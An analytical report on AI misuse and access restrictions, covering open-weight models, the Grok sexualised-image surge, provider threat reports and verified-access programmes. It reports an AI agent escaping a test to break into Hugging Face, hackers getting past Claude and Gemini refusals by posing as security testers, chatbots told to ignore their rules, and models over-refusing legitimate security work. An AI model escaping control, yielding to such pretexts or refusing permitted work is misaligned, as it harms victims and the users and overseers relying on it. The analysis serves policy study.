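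After someone finds a flaw, developers still have to write a fix, ship it, and get people to install it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect users who are slow to update. Epoch's experiment with GLM-5.3 shows how an attacker can get around this kind of precaution, since the published code of a fix can be enough to work out the attack. A head start in finding flaws could even backfire if it produces hundreds of fixes that attackers can read before users install them.

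Critics argue that restrictions mostly handicap people who obey the law. About 100 security professionals, including Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made this case in an open letter three days after the government's order. According to Stan, they wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised two US presidents, told Stokel-Walker that banks and other critical infrastructure should be scanning their own systems with the best AI. He also argued that the US harms itself if its allies' infrastructure becomes easier to attack. He compared the order to US rules in the early 1990s that treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. The government loosened many of those controls later in the decade.

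The comparison with encryption is only partly convincing, because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, whereas a model that writes exploits can directly harm other people. But in both cases, a country can control what its own companies sell far more easily than what foreigners write and publish.

The case for delaying attackers conflicts much less with the concern about handicapping defenders if defenders keep their access. Verified access is meant to give defenders the restricted abilities before open models catch up. The June suspension was a bad way to delay attackers, whether or not delay is worthwhile in general, because for nearly three weeks it took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders and left attackers with every other model.

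Open weights help defenders too, and people disagree about which side gains more. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, who runs the company, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls this argument overstated, because hospitals can't change their defenses in a week the way ransomware gangs can change tactics. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, which often run old equipment that they can't easily update. Delangue's point is stronger for software companies that can ship a fix to every customer overnight.

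In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to find some problems with the model, but far too short for everyone else to fix their software.

### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

Both sides of the debate over open weights appeal to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to be able to monitor them and act later. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but they were far worse at hacking than today's.

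Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want access to be more restricted for more capable or more autonomous systems. They would let anyone download models meant for learning but keep the weights of the most capable models off public sites. Independent bodies would decide which group each model belongs in. Toh and Jain reject the argument that a frontier model may as well be open because weaker ones already are. Their position follows from the formula if the frontier model can do things the weaker ones can't, because r is then low. It is less persuasive once an equally capable model is available for download.

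Developers who compare each new open model only with the previous one can miss how risk accumulates. Suppose each model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, and each developer judges that increase acceptable. After seven releases the risk has almost doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), although nobody approved a doubling. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in January 2026, would show the total increase, but it could also lead a developer to withhold a model for little benefit.

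Developers can also fail to restrict their models because each one takes the others' behaviour as given. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and d = 0.9. If only one restricts its model, r is 1 and it removes 8% of the harm from its own route, so it might reasonably decide not to. If both restrict theirs and the next-best model has an r of 0.2, the figure rises to 66%. This is a good reason for governments and companies to agree on release conditions, and to include the developers of open-weight models in those agreements. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk covered certain closed models but not, so far, open ones.

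## Where misuse has been observed

In January 2026 most people lost one way of making images with the chatbot Grok, while other ways stayed open. This is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on displacement in AI. A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for some people and not others without a researcher arranging it. Researchers know fairly well what happened on the restricted route, but very little about where its users went.

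### The Grok restrictions of January 2026

Grok belongs to xAI, a sister company of the social network X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report on both companies, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), describes three ways to use Grok. X users could tag the @Grok account in a public thread, and it would reply there. They could also talk to Grok privately inside X, or use a separate app and website. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Clicking it took users to the separate website.

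On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and users flooded @Grok with requests to undress women in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They ran 525,000 of these through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

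The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the group's total as 4.6 million images, which implies about 3 million sexualised ones. The group's figure is higher partly because it included men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in the total. Because that count is small, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

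X and xAI then restricted Grok's image tools in stages. On 9 January (8 January by the companies' account), @Grok began replying that users needed a subscription to make or edit images. TechSpot (2026) reported that free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, or by long-pressing an image in its app. The separate Grok app also remained free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced that @Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images on X in countries where they are illegal.

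xAI told the Canadian regulator that its filters covered private chats and the separate app from 14 January. If so, they worked badly. Nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. It complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kind of request. A blocked user's easiest alternative was therefore another way into Grok, and the "Edit Image" button led straight to it.

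### Before and after on X

Two organisations have published figures that help to compare the periods. The European non-profit AI Forensics did so in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, did so in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026).

| Measure | Before or during the surge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sampled @Grok images showing people in minimal attire (AI Forensics) | 53%, 25 December to 1 January | Under 10%, 13–14 January |
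| Share of @Grok images made for verified accounts (AI Forensics) | 22% | Virtually all |
| Posts asking Grok to change a woman's appearance (ISD) | Most of the 428,000 found between November and 1 April, concentrated between late December and 11 January | 33,000 in February, 15,000 in March |
| Grok's "unwanted sexual content violations" (X) | No total published | About half the earlier level, by March |

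The first two rows allow a rough estimate of the fall on the restricted route. Suppose verified users made as many images as before and everyone else stopped, so that the total dropped to 22% of its old level. The number of images showing people in minimal attire would then be

0.22 × 0.10 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4% of what it had been, a fall of 96%. The real fall may have been smaller, because some people probably bought a subscription to carry on. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users had targeted, told Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, that many of the accounts attacking her were already verified.

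AI Forensics took its later sample on 13 and 14 January, when the second announcement had barely taken effect. Most of the drop must therefore have come from the paywall, the first filters (which xAI dates to 8 January) or people losing interest. X itself claimed a much smaller drop, of half, but the regulator pointed out that nobody outside the company knows which total had halved.

Several things besides the restrictions changed that fortnight. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and newspapers covered the affair every day. The craze, which started with a joke about bikinis, might also have faded by itself within weeks. Without a similar group of users whom X did not restrict, it is impossible to say how much of the decline the restrictions caused.

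### Where Grok's users went

Some people certainly used the routes that stayed open. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, dates the analysis to 19 January, five days after the second round of limits. There is no matching sample from December to compare this with. xAI had offered a "spicy" mode for adult content since August 2025, so many of these users may already have been using these routes before the limits. When the Canadian regulator asked for a breakdown of harmful deepfakes on the separate app, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce one.

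Others may have gone to "nudify" sites, which remove the clothes from people in uploaded photos. ISD found 181 websites where people could make sexualised images or videos from photos of real people. The sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month between December and March. The ten largest received 161 million visits from December to February, 1.3 million of them through links on X. Both periods include weeks before and after the restrictions, and ISD doesn't separate the two. The only earlier count to hand, in Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), is just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. Indicator tracked a different set of sites, so the higher ISD figure isn't evidence that many users moved to these sites from Grok.

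The February and March figures show that people kept asking @Grok for such pictures long after it had largely stopped making them. Requests more than halved between those two months, which could mean that people gave up or found something else. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that researchers told WIRED in June that the filters seemed to have reduced undressing images of real people, and that users were complaining about this on Reddit and deepfake forums. People who complain on deepfake forums could easily hear about alternatives there. No published study appears to have followed the same people from X to another route or tool, so the share who switched (d in the formula for displaced harm) is unknown.

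Even if many users did switch, the harm probably fell. ISD found that a common motive was to humiliate a woman in public, and @Grok posted its pictures underneath her own, where her friends and followers would see them. The private routes have no such audience unless the user shares the result. But they produced far more explicit images than @Grok did, so a smaller number of displaced users could still do serious damage. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial part of the abuse on 7 January, so what they did next matters more than what the average user did.

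### Abuse imagery made with downloaded models

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected posts from 4chan's Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026, just after the Grok restrictions. They identified 24,105 sexual AI images and videos of real people and used a commercial detector to identify which models had probably made them. Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 42.4% of the images they could attribute. Wan, a downloadable video model, accounted for 66.5% of the videos. They saw only a few cases of users bypassing the restrictions of a general-purpose hosted service.

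The data can't show whether this is where Grok's users ended up, because Cui and colleagues started collecting after the restrictions and have no earlier level to compare with. They also left 2,363 images out of the count by model because the detector tends to misclassify them as real photographs. These were real photos in which somebody had altered only the clothing, which is much closer to what people had been asking @Grok for.

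Most people on the board seem not to run a model themselves. They post a photograph and wait for an image from one of a small group of "providers", who have the hardware and know-how to make it. The most prolific provider made 780 items in under six weeks. Nudify sites sell much the same service for as little as $1 per image, and ISD reports that they typically run on downloadable models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. If a mainstream app refuses a request, the user can still get the image from an unguarded model without installing anything, so the technical difficulty of self-hosting gives victims only limited protection.

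Removing the models from hosting sites has had limited success. Cui and colleagues found that 98.7% of the explicit models shared on the board came through a single archive. At least one original host had deleted 63% of the models on that archive, but people could still download them.

Modified open-weight image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such material. The IWF identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better video models probably explain most of that rise, though the count also depends on where analysts look.

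Offenders have a reason to choose a downloaded model from the start, because a provider that notices their requests can report them to the police. If they never tried a guarded service, its restrictions did not directly push them away, but fear of detection still influenced their choice.

People also combine routes. In January 2026 the IWF told the BBC that members of a dark-web forum had posted sexualised images of girls that they said they had made with Grok. One of them had then used another company's tool to turn such an image into something more severe. The formula treats the second tool as a substitute for the first, but this offender used both. Stricter safeguards on Grok might have prevented the second image too, or the offender might have started with a different picture.

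### Threat reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Companies that host models regularly report misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, sometimes over $500,000. It also described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped romance scammers write to their victims and advertised Claude as one of its models. The person running the bot was in the position of an operator, so the scammers had no dealings with Anthropic.

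In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic didn't say in the report whether another company had turned them away first.

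Two other cases do include a refusal. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini had declined to help a hacker with links to China. The hacker stayed on the same route but claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, and Gemini then helped.

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and OpenAI saw signs that the campaign had gone ahead anyway only because the user later returned to ChatGPT for help with the paperwork. This is about as close as the provider reports come to showing displacement of misuse to other tools.

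OpenAI also noted in October 2025 that some of the groups it banned were using several companies' models at once, for example by having ChatGPT write prompts for another company's video generator. If one provider closes such a group's account, the group can turn to the other models it already uses, so its d is probably close to 1 for any task those models can do.

Google's November 2025 report also covered malware from APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. After infecting a computer, the malware used an AI model to write its commands. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder, has public weights, but the hackers didn't run it themselves. The malware sent its requests to Hugging Face's API, and Hugging Face could in principle have detected and blocked them.

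### Criminal chatbots and exposed servers

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have offered chatbots that supposedly have no limits. The first well-known one, WormGPT, ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products sold under the same name, in 2025 research cited by Casper and colleagues. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The other used Grok through xAI's API, with instructions to ignore its rules.

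Customers of these two chatbots probably thought they were buying similar products, but only the Grok version depended on an account that the model's developer could close. *Malla*, an older study by Lin and colleagues (2024), examined 212 malicious services and found the same mix of hosted and downloaded models. So not every criminal chatbot is evidence about open weights.

The sellers advertise products that don't refuse requests, and presumably some of their customers have met refusals elsewhere. But the advertisements are poor evidence of what buyers did beforehand. Some of these products are also scams, and anyone who buys one has moved to a route where r, the relative harm of an attempt, is zero.

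Researchers can observe a little self-hosting directly when people leave their servers open to the internet. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed machines in 130 countries over 293 days, all running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting. They could read the standing instructions for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity.

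This scan is one of the few direct measurements of what people do with self-hosted models, but its sample is skewed because it includes hobbyists who forget to set a password and misses careful criminals. The models' instructions show what somebody set them up to do, but not whether anyone used them for that. The open machines are also a risk themselves, because strangers can send them requests without an account, payment or their own hardware.

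| Record | Route | Had anyone blocked the user first? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images in private Grok conversations, January 2026 | The developer's own app and website | Some may have lost access on X; no figures exist |
| Images and videos on 4chan | Mostly downloaded models, often run by another member | Unknown |
| AI-generated child abuse imagery | Mostly modified downloaded models | Unknown; many probably avoided guarded services |
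| Extortion and espionage with Claude Code | Hosted model | Not reported |
| Hacker who claimed to be in a contest | Gemini throughout | Yes, Gemini refused at first |
| Smear campaign against Takaichi | Unknown after ChatGPT refused | Yes |
| APT28's malware | Open-weight model on another company's API | Not reported |
| Criminal chatbots | Hosted API or downloaded model, resold | Unknown |
| Exposed servers | Self-hosting | Unknown |

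### Why misuse on hosted services is easier to see

Providers can search their own traffic for misuse and publish what they find. Misuse of self-hosted models becomes known only through its results, such as a picture on a forum or malware on a victim's network, and it is often unclear from these which model was used. For example, a phishing email in good English could have been written with ChatGPT, with a downloaded model or by a criminal without AI.

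This bias can make a safeguard look successful when it has only moved misuse elsewhere. Suppose 2,000 people misuse AI models, half on a hosted service and half on their own machines. The provider detects half of those on its service, and outsiders discover 2% of the rest, so the public record contains 500 + 20 = 520 cases. A new classifier then causes 600 people to switch from the service to their own machines. The record now contains 200 + 32 = 232 cases, a fall of 55%, although 2,000 people are still misusing models. The numbers are hypothetical, but any large difference in detection rates produces the same effect.

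The bias also affects comparisons between hosted services. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour from @Grok over one day in early January. The five other leading deepfake sites averaged 79 an hour, as Nolan reports. @Grok published everything it made in those threads, whereas nudify sites usually give the picture to the customer privately. The figures therefore show that Grok was by far the largest public source of such images, but not necessarily that it made 85 times as many as the other sites did on average.

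Companies also choose what to publish. A threat report usually describes accounts that the company found and closed, so it can't include the ones it missed. A company that looks harder will also appear to have a worse problem. A provider has less data to search under zero data retention. Outsiders could correct for some of this if they had access to the platforms, but Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into this kind of abuse.

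### How easily each kind of misuse moves

Image abuse looks like the easiest kind of misuse, technically, to move to self-hosted models. SDXL needs only 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have, and a single photograph of the victim is enough. But a great many people in the Grok surge were joining in with something they saw on their screens. Most of them had probably never visited a nudify site and may not have bothered to look for one. The 4chan board shows that restrictions on mainstream apps would do little to hinder the committed minority.

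Fraud should also move easily, because a romance scammer needs fluent, friendly messages in large numbers, and modest open-weight models have been able to write those for years. Fraudsters also work for money and expect to lose accounts. A hosted model mainly offers them convenience, and the Telegram bot in Anthropic's report shows that others can provide that too. Closing a scammer's account probably causes some delay and expense but prevents few scams in the long run.

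The hacking cases are harder to interpret. In the Google and Anthropic reports, capable hackers lied to a guarded model when they could have used an unguarded one that never refuses. That suggests they thought the hosted models were worth the extra effort, which is consistent with the large gaps in performance on difficult attacks. But providers don't see the hackers who left after one refusal or never came, so the reports can't show what share of hackers switch to unguarded models. APT28's choice of a fairly small open-weight model suggests that hackers don't need the best model for simple tasks like writing commands to collect files.

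Hardly any misuse involving biological weapons has been observed. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, treats the first major AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack by terrorists as still to come. Providers can count suspicious questions, but most of these come from students and scientists. The lack of known attacks doesn't show that the safeguards worked, because such attacks were extremely rare before AI as well. Estimates of d for biology have to rely on arguments about how determined and skilled would-be attackers would be.

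### Data that would show displacement directly

A convincing study needs to measure both the restricted route and the alternatives, from well before the restriction until well after it, and to estimate what would have happened without it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest for sexual deepfakes, though it studied a law and a website closure instead of a restriction on a model. In late April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing such images. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, shut down within a week.

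Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three other forums weekly from November 2024 to September 2025. For each forum, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections that had followed the same trend as its deepfake section before the two events. After the events, the deepfake section rose above this mix on all three forums and the increases lasted, which means that something specific to deepfakes had changed.

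The study attributes the rise mostly to activity moving from one site to others. This is plausible, but the other sections contain little AI-generated material, so using them as a control can't remove the effect of better AI tools, which would have increased activity in the deepfake sections anyway. On one forum, the rise began before either event. The study also counts posts and contributors on each site without matching people between sites, so it can't show how many of the newcomers came from MrDeepfakes.

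The same approach would work for Grok, and it is easier there because X blocked the images only in some countries, including Britain. ISD estimates that the ten largest nudify sites had 3.1 million visits from Britain between December and February, or about 240,000 a week. As a made-up example, suppose British visits rose from 240,000 a week before the block to 270,000 after it, while visits from similar countries without a block rose by 5%. Without the block, Britain would have had 252,000 visits a week, so the other 18,000 would be a fair estimate of displacement. If X also disclosed that 90,000 people in Britain had been making such images each week, and each person who switched visited a nudify site once a week, then d would be 18,000 ÷ 90,000 = 0.2.

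Britain was also making it a crime to create these images. The law could discourage people from using any route, which would make displacement look smaller than it would be under a company's restriction alone. Malaysia and Indonesia, which blocked Grok entirely, would also be useful cases to study, although some people there will have got round the block with software that hides their location.

Providers could measure part of d themselves. They already know how many people reword a request after a classifier blocks it, how many go back to ordinary requests, and how many never return. Two providers could also compare scrambled versions of the payment details on banned accounts to see how many reappear at the other company within a month, without either learning who the other's customers are. Neither method would detect people who download a model. To measure that, researchers would need to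 count repeatedly which models made the images or malware they find, starting several months before a restriction takes effect.

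## Who bears the cost of unequal restrictions

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company's security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack using leading models through their APIs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The security company Cisco Talos later identified the intruder as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test in which its safeguards were deliberately switched off.

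Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But the safeguards did delay an honest user in an emergency, and they burden some honest users much more than others.

### Refusals of legitimate security work

The most detailed evidence comes from a contest in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from the contest, using three models from 2024. Every request was legitimate. The study counted both vague advice and outright refusals as refusals.

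| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Mentioning that the student had permission | 21.8% |
| Containing such words and mentioning permission | 50.0% |
| About making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About reading logs | 0% |

The models refused students who said they had permission almost twice as often as students who didn't mention it. People may be more likely to mention permission when they ask for something sensitive, which could explain part of the gap. But when the researchers removed the statement from the requests that included it, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers make the same claim, like the hackers who told Claude they worked for a security company. An honest user therefore can't reliably overcome a refusal by explaining,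 which is a good reason to check identity outside the conversation.

The results don't show how often current models refuse such work. There also seems to be no representative survey of security professionals or biologists on this, so most recent evidence is testimony. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that safeguards hinder both researchers and network defenders. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix before the safeguards stopped it. He objected to sending in his passport, waiting for approval and giving up any exemption from data retention, so he used GLM-5.3 to confirm and fix the flaw.

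His account shows that a safeguard can delay a repair and push an honest user to another route. It can't show how common this is, because people whose requests go through rarely write about it.

### Different answers for different people

Some refusals depend on who appears to be asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreigner with little education and poor English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such gap. Claude sometimes refused to answer these users' questions on subjects such as anatomy and nuclear power, but answered the same questions for other users. Answering an exam question about anatomy is no more dangerous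 when the user has little education, so it is hard to see a safety reason for the difference.

Those models are old, but newer and smaller ones have related faults. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 responses from two open-weight models asked to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Refusals rose when the user claimed to be Black and fell to nearly zero when the request was in African American English, though the answers to the dialect requests were more negative, especially about politics and religion. The researchers wrote these requests with help from an AI model, so real speakers might get different results. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a small Llama 3 model treated the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" as a possible attack on a religious group and declined to respond.

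Safeguards also vary by language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plentiful training text, but only 43.9% in languages with little. Speakers of those languages get weaker protection from dangerous advice, and attackers can exploit this by translating requests into them. Models also refuse legitimate requests unevenly. When researchers asked models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate, a task content moderators might need, the models wrongly refused more often in Spanish. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this largely to swear words.

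A developer could reduce many of these differences without giving anyone special access, by testing its safeguards in more languages and with more kinds of users.

### Who can pass the checks

Verified access helps people who can prove that they are legitimate, which is easier for established organisations. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. A biologist at a famous university has a recognisable email address, a list of publications and a biosafety office, while an equally careful biologist at a new institute in Malawi may have none of these.

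Cybersecurity has the same problem. Anthropic doesn't admit individuals to the tiers that cover writing exploits. A lone tester could register a company and get it credited with discovering a new flaw, but that takes time. Some of the accreditations Anthropic accepts are national, such as the British government's CHECK and the American government's FedRAMP. A firm in Indonesia would have to rely on other evidence, such as credit for finding a flaw, which anyone can earn.

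Providers reply that they are widening access. OpenAI wants to serve legitimate defenders "large and small", using objective criteria and automated checks. By April 2026 it had reached over 1,000 open-source projects with free security scanning and had a $10 million grant programme. TechInformed reports that OpenAI also proposes to reach more defenders through intermediaries such as security vendors and industry bodies. These programmes could help a volunteer who maintains widely used software and has no time to apply for anything. But a free scan only gives the volunteer a list of flaws, and they would still need verified access to investigate whatever they like.

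It is also unclear whether automation makes the checks fairer. An automated check treats similar applicants alike and doesn't favour people who know someone at the company. But it may reject anyone whose career doesn't fit the form. For this reason, one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a human to assess the evidence. A sensible compromise would be to approve the easy cases automatically and have a person review every rejection.

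### Access outside the United States

When Anthropic first shared Mythos in April, it chose 12 US technology companies as its main partners and gave access to 40 other unnamed organisations. POLITICO asked officials at eight European cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Later that month Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not otherwise test their systems realistically, The Next Web reports. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, pointed out that a head start for defenders helps only if it reaches beyond companies the size of Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.

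Starting with those companies made sense because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it protects a clinic in Portugal as well as one in Ohio. But Microsoft won't check the clinic's own booking system. CEPA, a Washington think tank, offers other explanations for Europe's exclusion, including the risk of fines under the EU AI Act and declining trust between Washington and its allies. Neither has much to do with whether a particular European bank would misuse the model.

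The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency got access in early June. Soon afterwards, the US order against foreign nationals led Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable.

Nationality is a poor guide to danger. The law professor Théodore Christakis points out in *The Anthropic episode* that the order covered a French defender of critical infrastructure but not an American cybercriminal. He also thinks Europeans were wrong to see the order as aimed at them. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and export controls, which apply to foreigners, were probably the only legal tool it could use immediately. His explanation is plausible, and Americans lost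 the models too. But it also means that officials worried about hacking were left with a legal test based on citizenship.

### Privacy for customers who can negotiate

A bank may be able to get zero data retention, while someone who pays for their own subscription generally can't. This difference mattered in 2025, when a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, but not Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention.

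The usual defence of lighter restrictions on businesses is that they hold other people's confidential information. If a hospital's AI provider keeps no records, patients benefit most, and many of them could never negotiate such terms themselves. A large business can also monitor its own staff for misuse, whereas only the provider monitors an individual's account.

This justifies giving the hospital strong privacy, but it doesn't show that consumers need less. A person who asks a chatbot about an addiction, an abusive husband or their immigration status may have as much to lose from a leak as any bank. The better reason for keeping consumer data is that some misuse is visible only across many conversations. If providers can search for such misuse without letting staff read the text, as OpenAI's new system for businesses is meant to do, they should offer consumers the same protection wherever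 technically possible.

### Payment and profession as signs of trust

Anthropic doesn't offer its Cyber Verification Program on the free plan, and Pro subscribers pay extra for Mythos. X briefly imposed a cruder restriction by limiting @Grok's image tools to subscribers, although many of the accounts abusing them were already verified.

Requiring payment provides some protection, because a bank card links the account to a person and a banned user has to pay again. Large models are also expensive to run, so charging for them isn't unfair in itself. But a subscription may be too expensive for a student in a poor country, while a criminal who hopes for a $500,000 ransom can easily afford it or use a stolen card. Companies could let people verify their identity for free, then charge everyone the same price for use.

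A profession is better evidence than payment because it at least suggests a reason for the request, but it is still imperfect. The engineer with the one-line fix needed help because he was responsible for the product, and a baker who had built his own website would have needed the same help. A parent whose child has a rare infection may want to understand a virology paper as badly as any virologist.

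Providers can respond that ordinary users often get a slightly weaker model instead of nothing. That is reasonable for the parent, who mostly needs a clear explanation. It is less reassuring when the weaker model also refuses, or when the safeguard protects only the adult who is asking. A competent adult has a good claim to blunt information about the risks of their own medication, whatever their job.

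### What licensing of medicines and explosives can justify

Society already gives some people access to dangerous things that it denies to others. Doctors can prescribe morphine and quarries can buy explosives because they have a use for them, know how to handle them, and can lose their licences if they behave badly.

Any doctor knows how to poison people, but murderous doctors are rare. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says he believes this is because their long training also teaches them a moral code. Such training probably also puts off people who want to do harm quickly, but it didn't stop Harold Shipman, a British family doctor who murdered about 250 patients. If Schneier is right, AI models are dangerous partly because they give people a professional's abilities without the training that usually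 comes with them.

This supports treating an experienced penetration tester differently from a stranger. The analogy with licensing fails in several other respects.

Licensing bodies usually answer to the public. In the United States, a person who is refused a federal explosives licence can ask for a hearing and then go to court. Anthropic, by contrast, reserves the right to withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the programme's rules describe no appeal to anyone who was not involved in the original decision.

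Medicine licensing also restricts drugs far more than knowledge. Anyone can read a pharmacology textbook, but AI safeguards often block explanations. The comparison with medicines therefore works better when the model would carry out an attack than when it would describe one. It also suggests that people who can't get verified access should be able to hire someone who has it, much as a patient with no medical training can get morphine through a doctor. A small shop could do this if it can afford a tester.

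The most serious problem is copying. Explosives licences work partly because unlicensed buyers can't download explosives, but people can download open-weight models. If an open-weight model can do the same job as a restricted one, licensing the restricted one leaves defenders with what Łukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, calls in a teiss report an "asymmetric disadvantage".

The engineer asked why he needed to show ID to use an AI model when he could buy a kitchen knife without asking permission. The knife seems about the right comparison for a one-line repair. A working exploit is closer to explosives, because it may threaten thousands of websites at once, while a knife endangers people nearby. A rule that treats both tasks as "cybersecurity" will be too strict for the repair or too lax for the exploit.

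### Open weights and concentrated power

Open weights appeal to people who distrust AI companies as well as to people those companies turn away. A handful of companies decide what their most capable models will do and for whom, and governments can pressure them. In June 2026, a single US government order led to the withdrawal of a model that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls but could withdraw access again.

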